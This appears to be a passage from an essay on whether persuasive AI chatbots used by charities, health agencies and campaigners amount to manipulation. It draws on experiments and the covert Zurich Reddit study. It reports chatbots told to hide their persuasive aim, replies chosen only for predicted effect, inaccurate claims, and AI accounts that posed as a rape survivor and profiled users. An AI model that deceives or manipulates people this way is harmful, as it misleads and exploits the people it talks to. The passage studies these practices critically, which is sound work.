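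In the first four rows, a nudge brings people's actions into line with what they want overall. In the last two, it pushes against what they want, which Bovens finds more worrying. His example of social benefits is a person who sees no benefit in giving to charity.

The table also limits what the health agency can claim. Hong Kong's smokers scan a code because they want to quit, but the hypothetical agency texts everyone on the clinics' lists, including people who have decided to keep smoking. The agency can't say it is helping those people do what they want, only that quitting would be good for them, which is ordinary paternalism.

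### People who already meant to give

The middle position can cover some donors, because people fail to give in the same ways that they fail to save. Someone reads about malaria, decides to set up a monthly gift, gets interrupted and forgets. A chatbot that texts them a link the next morning helps both the donor and a family without a mosquito net. The donor's problem is inertia, so the gift belongs in the table's second row even though the money benefits someone else.

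The best argument for using persuasive AI to mobilize people is that it can help them act on goals they already hold, and advocacy groups can make this argument too. A tenant who intends to sign a petition but never does is in much the same position as an employee who intends to join the pension plan but never does. The finding that petition chatbots increased signing mainly among people who already supported the petition fits this argument, but it could also mean that sympathizers are easier to pressure.

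The argument is narrower than fundraisers might hope, because people's goals are often vague. Many people think they should give more to charity but have no particular charity in mind. Davies (2024) points out in *Guided Choices* that someone who asks a search engine or chatbot about charities has probably already decided to give, so the tool influences where and how they give. Unlike a GPS, which takes drivers to the address they entered, a charity's chatbot that responds to "I'd like to do some good" by promoting mosquito nets has chosen the cause for the user.

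The amount people want to give is vaguer still. Sunstein and Thaler describe a study that asked people how much they would pay to reduce their yearly risk of death on the roads by 4 in 100,000. People would pay at most £149 when the questions began at £25, but at least £232 when they began at £75. If the opening figure changes what people think their own safety is worth this much, it probably also changes what a donor thinks is the right monthly gift. A chatbot that opens by suggesting £20 may be creating the goal it claims to help the donor meet.

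### How to tell whether the goal is theirs

Organizations will be tempted to assume that everyone they text shares their goals. Bovens suggests two tests of whether a preference is genuine. It should fit with the rest of what the person wants, and it should last once the nudging stops. A customer who signs a timeshare lease with a clever salesperson in the room wants it in some sense, but the purchase may not fit with anything else the customer wants. If a fox gives up on grapes it can't reach, but goes back to eating them as soon as someone lowers the vine, it never really lost its taste for them.

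Sunstein and Thaler offer cruder methods for a planner who doesn't know what people want. The planner can choose what most people would choose if they had to say, require everyone to make an explicit choice, or pick the arrangement that the fewest people opt out of. The last method is risky for a charity, because donors who never cancel a direct debit may be happy with it or may have forgotten about it. If they have forgotten, the charity would be counting as consent the same inertia that once stopped them from giving.

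Asking people about their goals is better, if the question comes before the persuasion. A donor who ticked "remind me in January" has stated a goal that the chatbot had no part in forming. But when a resident agrees, four messages into a series of easy questions, that "people who care about rents should act", the chatbot has helped form the goal. The resident may still be reasoning well from one answer to the next. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, argues that this is where the danger of manipulation lies, because designers can rely on people to guide themselves toward the designers' ends.

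Resilience is also easy to test. The charity can write to new monthly donors after three months, tell them how much they have given, and make stopping as easy as continuing. The tenants' group can wait two days before submitting a signature and let residents withdraw it in the meantime. If many people change their minds, the chatbot was not helping them pursue goals they already held.

Even clear evidence that someone holds a goal doesn't always justify steering them toward it, because people can also turn away from a goal. Enoch imagines a son who takes away a dessert that his father had resolved not to eat. This serves the father's deep commitments, but if the father insists on having the dessert, the son is overriding him. Similarly, if a smoker asks a chatbot for stern messages on Monday and tells it to stop on Thursday, it should stop, even if on Monday the smoker would have wanted it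 to continue.

A critic could object that the middle position favours causes people already like. Davies similarly argues that donation platforms that aim to satisfy donors would make things even harder for unpopular causes, because their algorithms would learn from past donations, which go disproportionately to large organizations. Some fundraisers also see challenging donors' assumptions as part of their job. But the middle position still allows a prisoners' charity to try to change minds, as long as it uses reasons rather than steering with people who don't yet share its goal.

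### Chatbots that adapt to each reply

Read literally, the definition of a nudge covers nearly every chatbot, even one that pestered someone for two weeks, because the user can always put the phone down. It is therefore more useful to ask whether the reasons for accepting ordinary nudges, such as placing salad at eye level, also apply to chatbots.

The legal scholar Karen Yeung thinks data-driven systems are different in kind from ordinary nudges. Davies quotes her account of "hypernudges", which are more powerful than a nudge like placing salad prominently because they are "networked, continuously updated, dynamic and pervasive". Yeung wrote in 2017 about systems that rearrange what people see on a screen. A chatbot that learns from each refusal what to try next fits her description even better.

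Later writers have asked who is responsible for such a system and whether people can avoid it. Davies cites Mills and Sætra on the problem of responsibility when an autonomous system designs the choice. The tenants' group wanted signatures, but perhaps nobody there decided that this resident should hear about her neighbour's eviction at nine in the evening. Davies also borrows Daniel Susser's phrase "burden of avoidance". A shopper can decline a checkout donation with one tap, but an adaptive system can try again with a different appeal.

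The persuasion is also harder to see. The resident can read every message, but she can't see that the chatbot chose a particular one because an earlier answer suggested she was lonely. Unlike a watchful cafeteria customer, who can see the whole counter, she sees only the messages chosen for her. Telling her that the system adapts would help, but it might not make the next message any easier to refuse. De Marco and Douglas, in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, treat transparency and resistibility as separate properties, and an organization that relies on the middle position has to provide both.

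Ordinary nudges are also tolerable partly because they are fairly weak. Enoch assumes that well-made nudges work, but cites two papers from 2022 that give reasons to doubt it. Maier and colleagues reanalysed a large body of nudge research and found no evidence of an average effect after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print striking results and ignore dull ones. DellaVigna and Linos found that nudges raised take-up by an average of 8.7 percentage points in trials published in academic journals, but by only 1.4 points across all the trials run by two large American nudge units.

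The petition chatbots raised signing by 19.7 points. This is only loosely comparable to the effects of government nudges, because signing a petition during an experiment is easier than much of what governments ask of people. But Enoch holds that a nudge threatens autonomy more as its effect grows, and an organization can't use the mildness of cafeteria nudges to defend a chatbot that may be many times stronger. It would need to show that good reasons accounted for most of the difference, or else make its chatbot easier to resist. For example, the health agency could let smokers decide in advance how often the chatbot may text and which subjects it may raise, and have it stop the first time a smoker says "not tonight".

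## Does persuasive AI give people reasons or pressure them?

Researchers can partly test whether a chatbot persuades people by giving them good reasons, and the answer matters to all four positions. If it does, the health agency, the charity and the tenants' group hardly need to justify using it, because few people object to honest argument, but if it relies on pressure or misinformation, they have to show that their cause justifies it. Several large experiments suggest that the answer is different for changing people's minds than for collecting their signatures.

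### Facts change attitudes

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after a conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Each chatbot followed one of eight instructions. The basic one was only to be as persuasive as it could. Others included telling stories, putting the case in terms of the listener's own values (moral reframing), and concentrating on facts and evidence.

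The instruction to use facts worked best, moving attitudes by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. Moral reframing did worse than the basic instruction. Types of conversation with more checkable claims tended to move people further, by about 0.3 points per claim. Tailoring the argument to what the researchers knew about each person added less than half a point. This small effect is reassuring for anyone who feared that AI would persuade people mainly by finding their private weaknesses.

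The findings on accuracy are less reassuring. Fact-checking rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but the most persuasive set-ups tended to do worse. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and the accurate share fell from 78% to 62%. Making things up doesn't seem to have helped, since a model told to fabricate information made slightly more false claims and was no more persuasive. A likelier explanation for the drop in accuracy is that a chatbot trying to produce 25 facts in a few minutes runs out of accurate ones.

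### AI against debaters and canvassers

Volume also seems to explain why AI beats skilled people. In the first three studies of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, participants discussed one of ten British policy questions by text with either an AI or a human. The researchers gave the humans a lot of help, including prizes of up to £1,000 for the best of the trained or selected persuaders. The table shows how much each group changed people's attitudes compared with a control group.

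| Persuader | Preparation | Attitude effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | None | 4.7 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | The tournament itself | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | Chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | Practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place | 9.7 |
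| 19 professional canvassers | Received the issues a week ahead | 6.9 |
| AI | An instruction to provide information | About 13 |

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and pace, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Participants also rated its arguments as much weaker and said they had learned much less. Their sense of being understood fell only about half as much, so the AI's lead does not seem to have come from charm. The researchers changed speed and length together, so it is unclear which mattered more.

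Persuasion did not depend on accuracy either. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far they moved people, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. The gap is modest, as expected, because accurate claims are part of the total. More worryingly, participants' sense that a partner had "lied or made things up" had almost no relationship with the share of that partner's claims that were false (the correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). People also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

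### Is a flood of claims a way of giving reasons?

The researchers suggest three possible explanations for why more claims persuade more people. Each claim may add a little weight. A longer list may be more likely to include the one point a particular person cares about. Or people may take the sheer number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong.

Someone persuaded in either of the first two ways is responding to reasons, provided the claims are true. The last way is a shortcut that works fairly well with human speakers, because a person who can cite thirty facts about rent caps has usually studied the subject. It is unreliable with a chatbot, which can cite thirty facts on either side of almost any question.

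Some of the main theories of manipulation fit these results better than others. On one version of the view that manipulation bypasses reason, it does so through hidden influence. This version gives little reason to object to the arguments themselves, because the reader can see all 294 words. But a critic could say that a person who receives so much argument at once has no time to think of objections.

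If the AI had bypassed people's judgement like that, its effects should have faded faster than those of human persuaders, because opinions formed without much thought tend not to last. The researchers surveyed 2,782 participants again, in most cases about ten months later. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's effect therefore didn't fade faster, but so little of either effect remained that this is weak evidence.

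The trickery account fits better, because many participants reasoned sensibly from premises that were partly false. However, in the best-known version, as Klenk summarizes it, a manipulator must be trying to make someone believe, want or feel something that the manipulator thinks is a mistake. A tenants' group that trusts its chatbot's facts isn't trying to do that. But a group is at least reckless if it asks for as many facts as possible, knowing that this can make models less accurate.

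Klenk's theory comes closest, because it defines manipulation by whether the persuader chose a method in order to reveal reasons. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk now describes manipulators as indifferent to revealing reasons rather than careless, since many of them plan with great care.

The 2025 experiments included an almost pure case of this. The researchers trained a model to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least a dozen possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. Among the open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and the share of inaccurate claims by 2.2 points. The system chose replies only for their predicted effect, so any sound argument in the chosen reply was there by luck. A charity that used such a system could not say that it had set out to give donors reasons, even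 if most of the replies did give reasons.

A flood of claims can therefore count as giving reasons, but the organization has to do some checking that people cannot do themselves. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's own scrutiny. Participants caught almost none of the errors, so the organization has to look for them before it sends the messages. It can also slow the chatbot down. Doing so made the AI 4.2 points less persuasive but still as persuasive as coached champion debaters, and a group with a good case can accept that loss.

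### When people end up better informed

Work on conspiracy theories provides the best evidence that AI can persuade people with good reasons. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that a short conversation with an AI made believers considerably less confident, and that the effect was still there two months later. Psychologists had often assumed that evidence could hardly shift such beliefs. In *Just the Facts* (2026), the same researchers tried to find out why the conversations worked by removing possible causes one at a time.

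They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and to rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100. In the first of two experiments, an ordinary debunking conversation lowered that confidence by 10.9 points. The researchers then varied the conversation:

| Change to the conversation | Fall in confidence (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 10.9 |
| The AI informs instead of persuading | 11.6 |
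| The AI writes about half as much, with a third fewer claims | 13.8 |
| People know in advance that it will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The AI may not use evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last change, which left the chatbot without evidence, made a reliable difference. The chatbot turned to stories, analogies and appeals to think about the victims of the events in question, but these did little. For conspiracy beliefs at least, facts account for most of the persuasion, and emotional appeals are a poor substitute.

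Cutting a third of the claims did not detectably weaken the effect, which is compatible with the political experiments, where the number of claims mattered a lot. At 0.3 points per claim, removing eight or nine claims would reduce the effect by less than three points, and this experiment could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven. A few well-chosen facts are also probably more persuasive against a belief that most of the evidence contradicts than on a question such as rent caps.

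A different experiment suggests that facts persuade people more when a conversation matches them to each person's own reasons for a belief. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, studied people who suspected a conspiracy behind the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 or the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Within days of each event, some discussed their theory with an AI, and others read a list of the known facts. The conversation lowered belief by 5.6 points more than the list did in the Trump case, and 6.5 points more in the Kirk case.

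The Trump case is also a good example of honest persuasion without many facts. Almost nothing was publicly known about the gunman, and the AI relied less on evidence than it did with older conspiracy theories. It spent more of the conversation urging caution and asking people what would support their suspicions. The lack of information was a good reason for them to be less certain.

AI can make people's beliefs more accurate even without arguing with them. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 500 American participants talked for ten minutes with a chatbot that answered as a typical supporter of the opposing party. Their estimates of the other side's views on environmental policy became 0.39 points more accurate on a five-point scale. But *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025) found no lasting improvement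 in people's ability to tell true from false, so those who want to stay well informed may have to keep asking AI.

### The same method in the service of falsehood

The techniques that correct false beliefs can also spread them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had a chatbot argue either for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory and raised it by 13.6 when it argued for it. The ordinary version was about as persuasive in both directions. Participants said the arguments for the conspiracy were stronger and told them more that was new to them.

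The researchers then told the chatbot to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Debunking remained about as effective, lowering belief by 11 points, but promoting conspiracies now raised belief by only 4.6 points. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the chatbot started to set out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to defend.

This suggests that a health agency with the evidence on its side should lose little persuasiveness by ordering its chatbot to tell the truth. An organization whose results collapse after it gives the same order has reason to doubt its case. The inference is less certain for the tenants' group, because the experiment used theories that were nearly all false, and the evidence on rent caps is mixed.

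Even the truthful chatbot moved some people towards false beliefs, mostly by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, which psychologists call paltering. This closely resembles what Breakey calls rational manipulation, except that Breakey's persuader sincerely believes the conclusion. A rule against false statements therefore isn't enough to prevent people from being misled, particularly since Breakey observes that persuaders usually present themselves as giving a complete case.

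The effects of later corrections also help to separate good persuasion from bad. After the conversations that promoted a conspiracy, a second chatbot corrected the false claims, and in the first experiment belief fell to 5.8 points below where it had started. In a later experiment, corrections after the debunking conversations left the effect of the debunking intact. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes rational persuasion as honest argument that leads people to authentically endorse their new beliefs. People have some claim to endorse a belief if they keep it after learning what was wrong with the case for it, but not if they drop it at once. The misleading chatbot had tricked participants by giving them bad information, but the corrections worked because participants could still follow an argument.

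An organization could run the same test on its own campaign. The tenants' group, for example, could fact-check a sample of conversations, send corrections to the affected residents, and count how many still supported the cap.

### What gets people to sign

Collecting signatures seems to work differently. The petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues involved 14,779 British adults and conversations of about seven minutes. People who agreed to sign were counted only if they then entered their name and email address on a separate page and accepted emails from the organization behind the petition. The chatbots raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second.

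The second study compared eight strategies. The examples in the table are invented, and imagine how the tenants' chatbot might use each one.

| Strategy | What the chatbot tries to do | What it might write |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional activation | Arouse empathy or outrage with vivid scenes of injustice | "Picture packing up your child's bedroom because the rent went up." |
| Implementation intentions | Settle when, where and how the person will act | "Could you do it on your phone as soon as we finish?" |
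| Identity labelling | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values | "You sound like someone who stands up for neighbours." |
| Commitment escalation | Move step by step from shared values to a pledge | "You said homes should be affordable. Will you promise to sign?" |
| Anticipated regret | Have the person imagine having done nothing | "How would you feel if it failed by a few names?" |
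| Facts about the issue | Build a case from evidence | "Rents here have risen faster than wages." |
| Facts about impact | Show what one person's action can achieve | "The council must debate any petition with 5,000 names." |
| Combined | Choose freely among all of these | Any of the above |

The combined strategy raised signing the most, by 23.7 points. Planning when and how to sign raised it by 21.2 points, and escalating commitments by 20.6. Facts about the issue raised it the least, by 16.2 points, though they had changed attitudes the most.

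The instructions that changed attitudes more did not produce noticeably more signatures in either study. How much people said they had learned closely tracked the change in their attitudes, but had no clear relationship with signing. The researchers could have missed a weak link, since they compared only 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first study and eight strategies in the second. The eight strategies also had such similar effects on signing that there was little pattern to find. Still, a charity can't assume that the chatbot that best explains its cause will also bring in the most signatures.

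A chatbot that stuck to facts about the issue still achieved about two-thirds of what the combined strategy did, so the results don't show that signing is just a matter of pressure. The tenants' group would lose seven or eight signatures for every 100 people the chatbot talked to if it used only facts. If the chatbot also helped people plan, the group might lose only two or three. Planning is the least objectionable of the other techniques, at least when the person already wants to sign. The experiment therefore gives little support to the claim that a group needs guilt, flattering labels or a series of growing commitments to succeed.

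Better tactics probably don't explain the whole rise between the two studies either. Both studies included the instruction to give facts about the issue, and its effect on signing rose from about 12 points to 16. The second study also had newer models, new participants and some different petitions.

The experiments also didn't test a chatbot that simply described the petition fairly and asked whether the person wanted to sign. People in the control group chatted about neutral subjects such as recycling. Some of the 19.7 points may therefore have come from bringing the petition to people's attention rather than from persuasion, and without that comparison nobody knows how much.

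### Helping supporters or exploiting them

The chatbots raised signing mainly among existing supporters, which may explain why facts about the issue did relatively badly. Someone who already objects to how farms treat pigs doesn't need more evidence that the treatment is bad. They still have to decide whether signing is worth a minute of their time and a stream of emails. Reasons to sign are different from reasons to support the cause, so supporters weren't necessarily ignoring reasons when facts about pigs did little to persuade them to sign.

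A chatbot respects a cause's supporters when it helps them decide whether to sign a petition. It can tell them what the petition might achieve, how long signing takes and whether they can unsubscribe later. Supporters who then sign are acting on a view they already held, and those who still decline have done so after considering the matter.

The ladder of commitments skips the question of whether petitions work, though a person can care about pigs and still think petitions are useless. Psychologists have studied this technique since 1966, when Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser described it in a paper called "Compliance without pressure". The technique involves no threats, as the title suggests, but the chatbot arranges the conversation so that refusing feels like hypocrisy, and the person's own wish to be consistent then pressures them to agree. On the pressure account of manipulation, that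 is enough to make the technique manipulative.

Anticipated regret is easier to judge by the trickery account. A supporter might reasonably feel a little regret at missing a chance to help. If the chatbot makes one missing name out of thousands feel like a betrayal, the feeling no longer fits the facts.

Supporters may also be less on their guard than opponents. Breakey notes that rational manipulation is typically easier when people agree, because the discussion seems cooperative. The chatbots were told to hide their persuasive purpose, which can only have added to that impression. A tenants' group's supporters are the people least likely to notice that it is pushing them, though the group may think pushing them is safe because they are on the same side.

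A campaign can find out whether its chatbot is helping hesitant supporters or pressuring them by having it ask what is holding them back. If many say they forgot or couldn't find the link, the chatbot is removing an obstacle, but if many say they don't want their name on a public list, further encouragement is an attempt to wear them down.

### Paid participants and small requests

All the British experiments paid their participants, at about £12 an hour in the two most recent papers. The money gave them a reason to keep talking that a tenant who gets a text during dinner doesn't have. Suppose one in 20 of the residents whom the tenants' group texts has a real conversation with the chatbot, and that it affects them as much as it affected the participants. A 19.7-point increase among those residents would yield about one extra signature for every 100 people texted.

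Hackenburg and colleagues think the difficulty of getting people to engage may limit such campaigns more than the choice of technique does. If so, an organization that wants more signatures will gain more by texting more people, more often, than by perfecting its messages. This would repeat the problem with Olive Cooke's letters, which were unreasonable in total even though each request was reasonable.

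The requests were also small. Signing took a minute or two, and in the separate study where AI raised more money than canvassers, people were giving away part of a £1 bonus. Hackenburg and colleagues say that researchers still need to test harder actions, such as dieting or getting vaccinated. Giving up smoking takes months, and for most of that time the smoker isn't talking to a chatbot. A health agency therefore can't use the petition results to argue that forceful messages will save lives.

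A small request, such as signing a petition, can still have lasting effects. Most of the AI's influence on opinions had disappeared within ten months, but a resident who signs after a persuasive conversation stays on the petition. That resident may doubt the rent cap again by the time the council discusses it, and the council will still count them as a supporter.

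## Does telling people about the AI make it acceptable?

Many people would distinguish mobilization from manipulation by openness. They would let a chatbot press someone quite hard as long as that person knows what is going on. This standard needs to specify what the person must know, because people in the petition experiments knew they were talking to an AI but not that it was trying to get their signature.

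The three facts in full disclosure have different uses. People who know that an AI is writing can ignore its talk of feelings and experiences. If they know who runs it, they can look up the organization or complain to it, and if they know what the organization wants, they can allow for a one-sided case. An experiment that came to light in 2025 was nearly the reverse of the petition experiments. People expected someone to try to change their minds but didn't know that an AI was doing it.

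### A covert experiment on Reddit

The Reddit forum r/changemyview has almost four million users. People post an opinion they accept may be wrong, others argue against it, and anyone whose mind changes awards a "delta" to the person who changed it. The forum bans undisclosed use of AI.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView from accounts that looked like ordinary users. Their anonymous draft report, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three kinds of reply, which they assigned to posts at random. For generic replies, the AI saw only the post. For personalized replies, another model first read up to 100 of the poster's earlier posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas,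 which users award when a comment changes their view. The system wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, an AI judge chose one in a knockout tournament, and the account posted it after a delay of at least ten minutes. A researcher reviewed every comment.

Personalized replies won a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17%, and those from the specially trained model 9%, compared with 3% for human replies. These figures are rough. The researchers dropped more than half of the 1,061 posts they answered because the posts later disappeared, and the human figure includes every direct reply, however casual. But the generic replies did better than about 96% of the forum's most experienced persuaders.

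Some of this success may have come from lying. In *META*, the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) listed accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, a patient who had received poor care abroad, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) used an AI model to classify 1,532 of the comments and found that 43% claimed a personal identity of some kind.

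According to the draft, no user ever suggested that an AI had written the comments. But within two weeks, Reddit had hidden the posts of 21 of the 34 accounts the researchers started with, as the researchers admitted in replies quoted in The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025).

### The defence and the outcome

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after it had ended. They apologized for breaking the forum's rules, but said the subject's "high societal importance" had made the study crucial "even if it meant disobeying the rules". They also pointed out that the forum's users ask for arguments against their own views. They added later that earlier experiments had mostly paid people who knew they were taking part. Such experiments couldn't show how people respond to a persuader they are unaware of, as they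 would be in a malicious campaign.

The moderators replied that they would have refused permission if asked. Users had signed up to argue with people and hadn't agreed to let an AI search their posting history for ways to influence them. The moderators also said that the researchers had switched from the values-based arguments in their approved plan to personalized ones without going back to the ethics committee. They asked the university to apologize, review its approval of the study and advise against publication.

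Before the study began, the university's ethics committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules in full, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. This advice was not binding. The university at first defended publication, saying the insights were important and the risks minimal. It gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter reviews. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish.

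Hardly anyone doubted that the researchers meant well. Logan MacGregor, one of the moderators, felt violated by the experiment but still called them well-meaning. The researchers also had a better argument for concealment than most charities have, because you can't learn how people react to a hidden AI if you tell them about it. The moderators answered that OpenAI had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum, but a copy can't show whether the person who wrote the post would have changed their mind. A charity can usually argue only that hiding the AI works better, and seldom that its aim requires it.

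However, the argument doesn't justify much of what the researchers did. They had to conceal who wrote the comments to study a hidden AI, but they didn't have to let it pose as a rape survivor. They also didn't need the personal profiles, which by their own figures raised the success rate by about one percentage point, well within the range of chance. And they falsely told the profiling model that users had consented, and instructed it not to worry about ethics.

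Munger makes a similar criticism in *do not worry about ethical implications*, from a position close to theirs. Munger has run online field experiments for nearly a decade and judges them by whether they can be expected to do good. But Munger finds it hard to imagine what the researchers' ethical review would have rejected if it allowed the invented rape survivor.

Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, told The Washington Post that high social value can sometimes justify deception in research. If she is right, the Zurich case doesn't rule out concealment for a good purpose, but it does show how easily people who start with one defensible secret add others that they don't need. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked, in a post quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), whether users would still trust that they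 were talking to people. The researchers could check each comment for harm, but it is easy to overlook the damage to trust, which came from the project as a whole.

### Warnings and labels

Experiments suggest that the effect of telling people about the AI depends on which fact they learn. Disclosure would be easier to recommend if it reliably weakened manipulation without affecting honest persuasion.

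*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a general warning that AI can be persuasive. In two experiments with 3,208 participants in total, some people saw the warning before a political conversation with a chatbot and others did not. The chatbot argued against each person's starting position unless that position was near the middle of the scale. The warning helped protect people against persuasion, although it disclosed nothing about the chatbot's instructions.

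In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) distinguished more carefully between telling people that they are talking to an AI and telling them that it is trying to persuade them. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The chatbot relied on facts and was instructed not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. One group saw no disclosure. Another saw a card, and then a banner throughout the chat, saying that they were talking to an AI. For the last group, the card also stated the position the chatbot would argue for and quoted its instructions in full, including the order to conceal its goal. The chatbot behaved the same way with everyone.

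| What people saw | Rise in support for the policy (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 |
| An AI label | 13.1 |
| An AI label, the chatbot's aim and its instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label made no meaningful difference, although 98% of those who saw it remembered it afterwards. It gave people no new information, since at least 98% of the group without a label said they had been talking to an AI.

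Telling people the chatbot's aim and instructions halved its persuasive effect. The researchers had already told everyone that the chat was outreach from "a campaign promoting this policy", so people could have worked out what the campaign wanted. But reading the chatbot's goal evidently reduced persuasion more than knowing roughly who was behind it. People who read the disclosure argued back more in their heads, but they did not leave sooner and wrote slightly more messages.

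An honest campaign might lose less than half of its effect. The card revealed both the chatbot's aim and its order to hide that aim, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Such an order would make almost any persuader look bad, but a charity that never gave one would have none to disclose.

Some people who were told about the AI may have sensibly discounted a one-sided argument, while others may have dismissed sound evidence because they disliked being targeted. The drop in persuasion therefore can't all be counted as manipulation avoided. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured how far opinions moved, but not whether the people who resisted ended up better informed.

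An earlier experiment on written messages supports the finding about labels. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), messages about public policies moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Labels naming an AI or a human as the author made no significant difference, even though 94.6% of the people shown a label believed it. Older results were more mixed. A survey of the field, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), describes one experiment in which people found arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI, and another in which the label barely reduced the persuasiveness of messages tailored to the reader's personality. Growing familiarity with AI may explain part of the difference between older and newer results, but the experiments also differed in their topics and in the human authors they compared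 with AI.

### When people know about the nudge

Disclosing ordinary nudges seems to weaken them less than it weakened the chatbot's arguments. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), George Loewenstein and colleagues asked people to fill in a hypothetical advance directive, which records the treatments someone would want if they became too ill to say. The form had one option already selected. This default still influenced people's choices when the researchers pointed it out, whether beforehand or afterwards with a chance to revise.

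In *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?*, Hendrik Bruns and colleagues (2018) found a similar result with money. A default amount raised people's contributions to climate protection, and telling them about the default's likely influence, its purpose or both did not weaken the effect.

These results should reassure anyone who feared that nudges work only in secret, but they give less reason to think that disclosure protects people. An argument is less persuasive when listeners learn that its source has a stake in the outcome, but a default can work by saving effort, and it saves just as much effort once people know about it. If the donation chatbot explains that it suggests £20 a month because higher suggestions raise more money, many donors may still give £20. Asking donors how much they want to give, without suggesting an amount, would protect them better.

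### Protection or consent?

An AI label can be worth having even if it doesn't change how persuasive the AI is, because it lets people decline a conversation they don't want to have with a machine. A consent form similarly lets patients refuse surgery, without changing how well the surgery works. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could not measure this benefit well because they required everyone to complete at least two rounds of chat.

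Labels also matter more where people can't tell whether they are dealing with an AI. In a chat window nearly everyone knows that an AI is replying, but on r/changemyview nobody seems to have known. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) found that readers trusted undisclosed AI-altered posts as much as human ones, and recommends that the platform disclose the use of AI. A text from a charity is more like a forum post, because it looks the same whether a person or an AI wrote it. Donors who mistake a chatbot for a volunteer may stay polite for longer, or feel that they are letting down someone who has given up an evening.

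Consent to one fact about a conversation doesn't extend to another that the person would also have wanted to know. Someone who keeps chatting after reading "I'm a virtual assistant" has agreed to talk to an AI, but not to be persuaded by it. An organization that treats the label as consent to everything that follows is using disclosure to protect itself. On r/changemyview, users had invited persuasion but had not agreed to hear it from an AI.

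Telling people afterwards is a poor substitute for telling them beforehand. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues debriefed people only after they had signed real petitions. Researchers can defend this more easily than campaigners could, because the participants had at least consented to being in a study.

Researchers can also disclose more in advance. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) used a consent form that warned participants, before the conversations, that what they read might be inaccurate. A tenants' group has no such agreement with the residents it texts. It could debrief them the next day by telling them that the chatbot was meant to get their signature and offering to remove their name. If the group expected many residents to withdraw their signatures after that message, it would have good reason to disclose the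 aim at the start.

### Is disclosure enough?

People who think disclosure is enough have two good arguments. First, if manipulation is essentially hidden influence, a persuader who hides nothing doesn't manipulate. Second, adults may choose to let others push them, as people do when they hire a strict fitness coach. A smoker who asks for stern messages, knowing who will send them and why, has little reason to complain about them. Disclosing the aim also answers Breakey's objection to one-sided argument.

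Disclosure doesn't remove every wrong. Nagging is done openly, and a false story is still false when its teller explains its purpose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants rated the chatbot as more manipulative when they knew its aim and instructions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that openness removes manipulation, though they may have been reacting to the order to conceal. Jaidka and Ahmed argue that rules requiring disclosure are not enough, and that independent auditors should examine how AI systems make themselves seem credible. Their own data suggest that labels would still help in some cases. An honest AI label under "I'm a male survivor" would have exposed the lie at once, but labels would have done much less about the comments that cited outside sources, which were 75% of the total.

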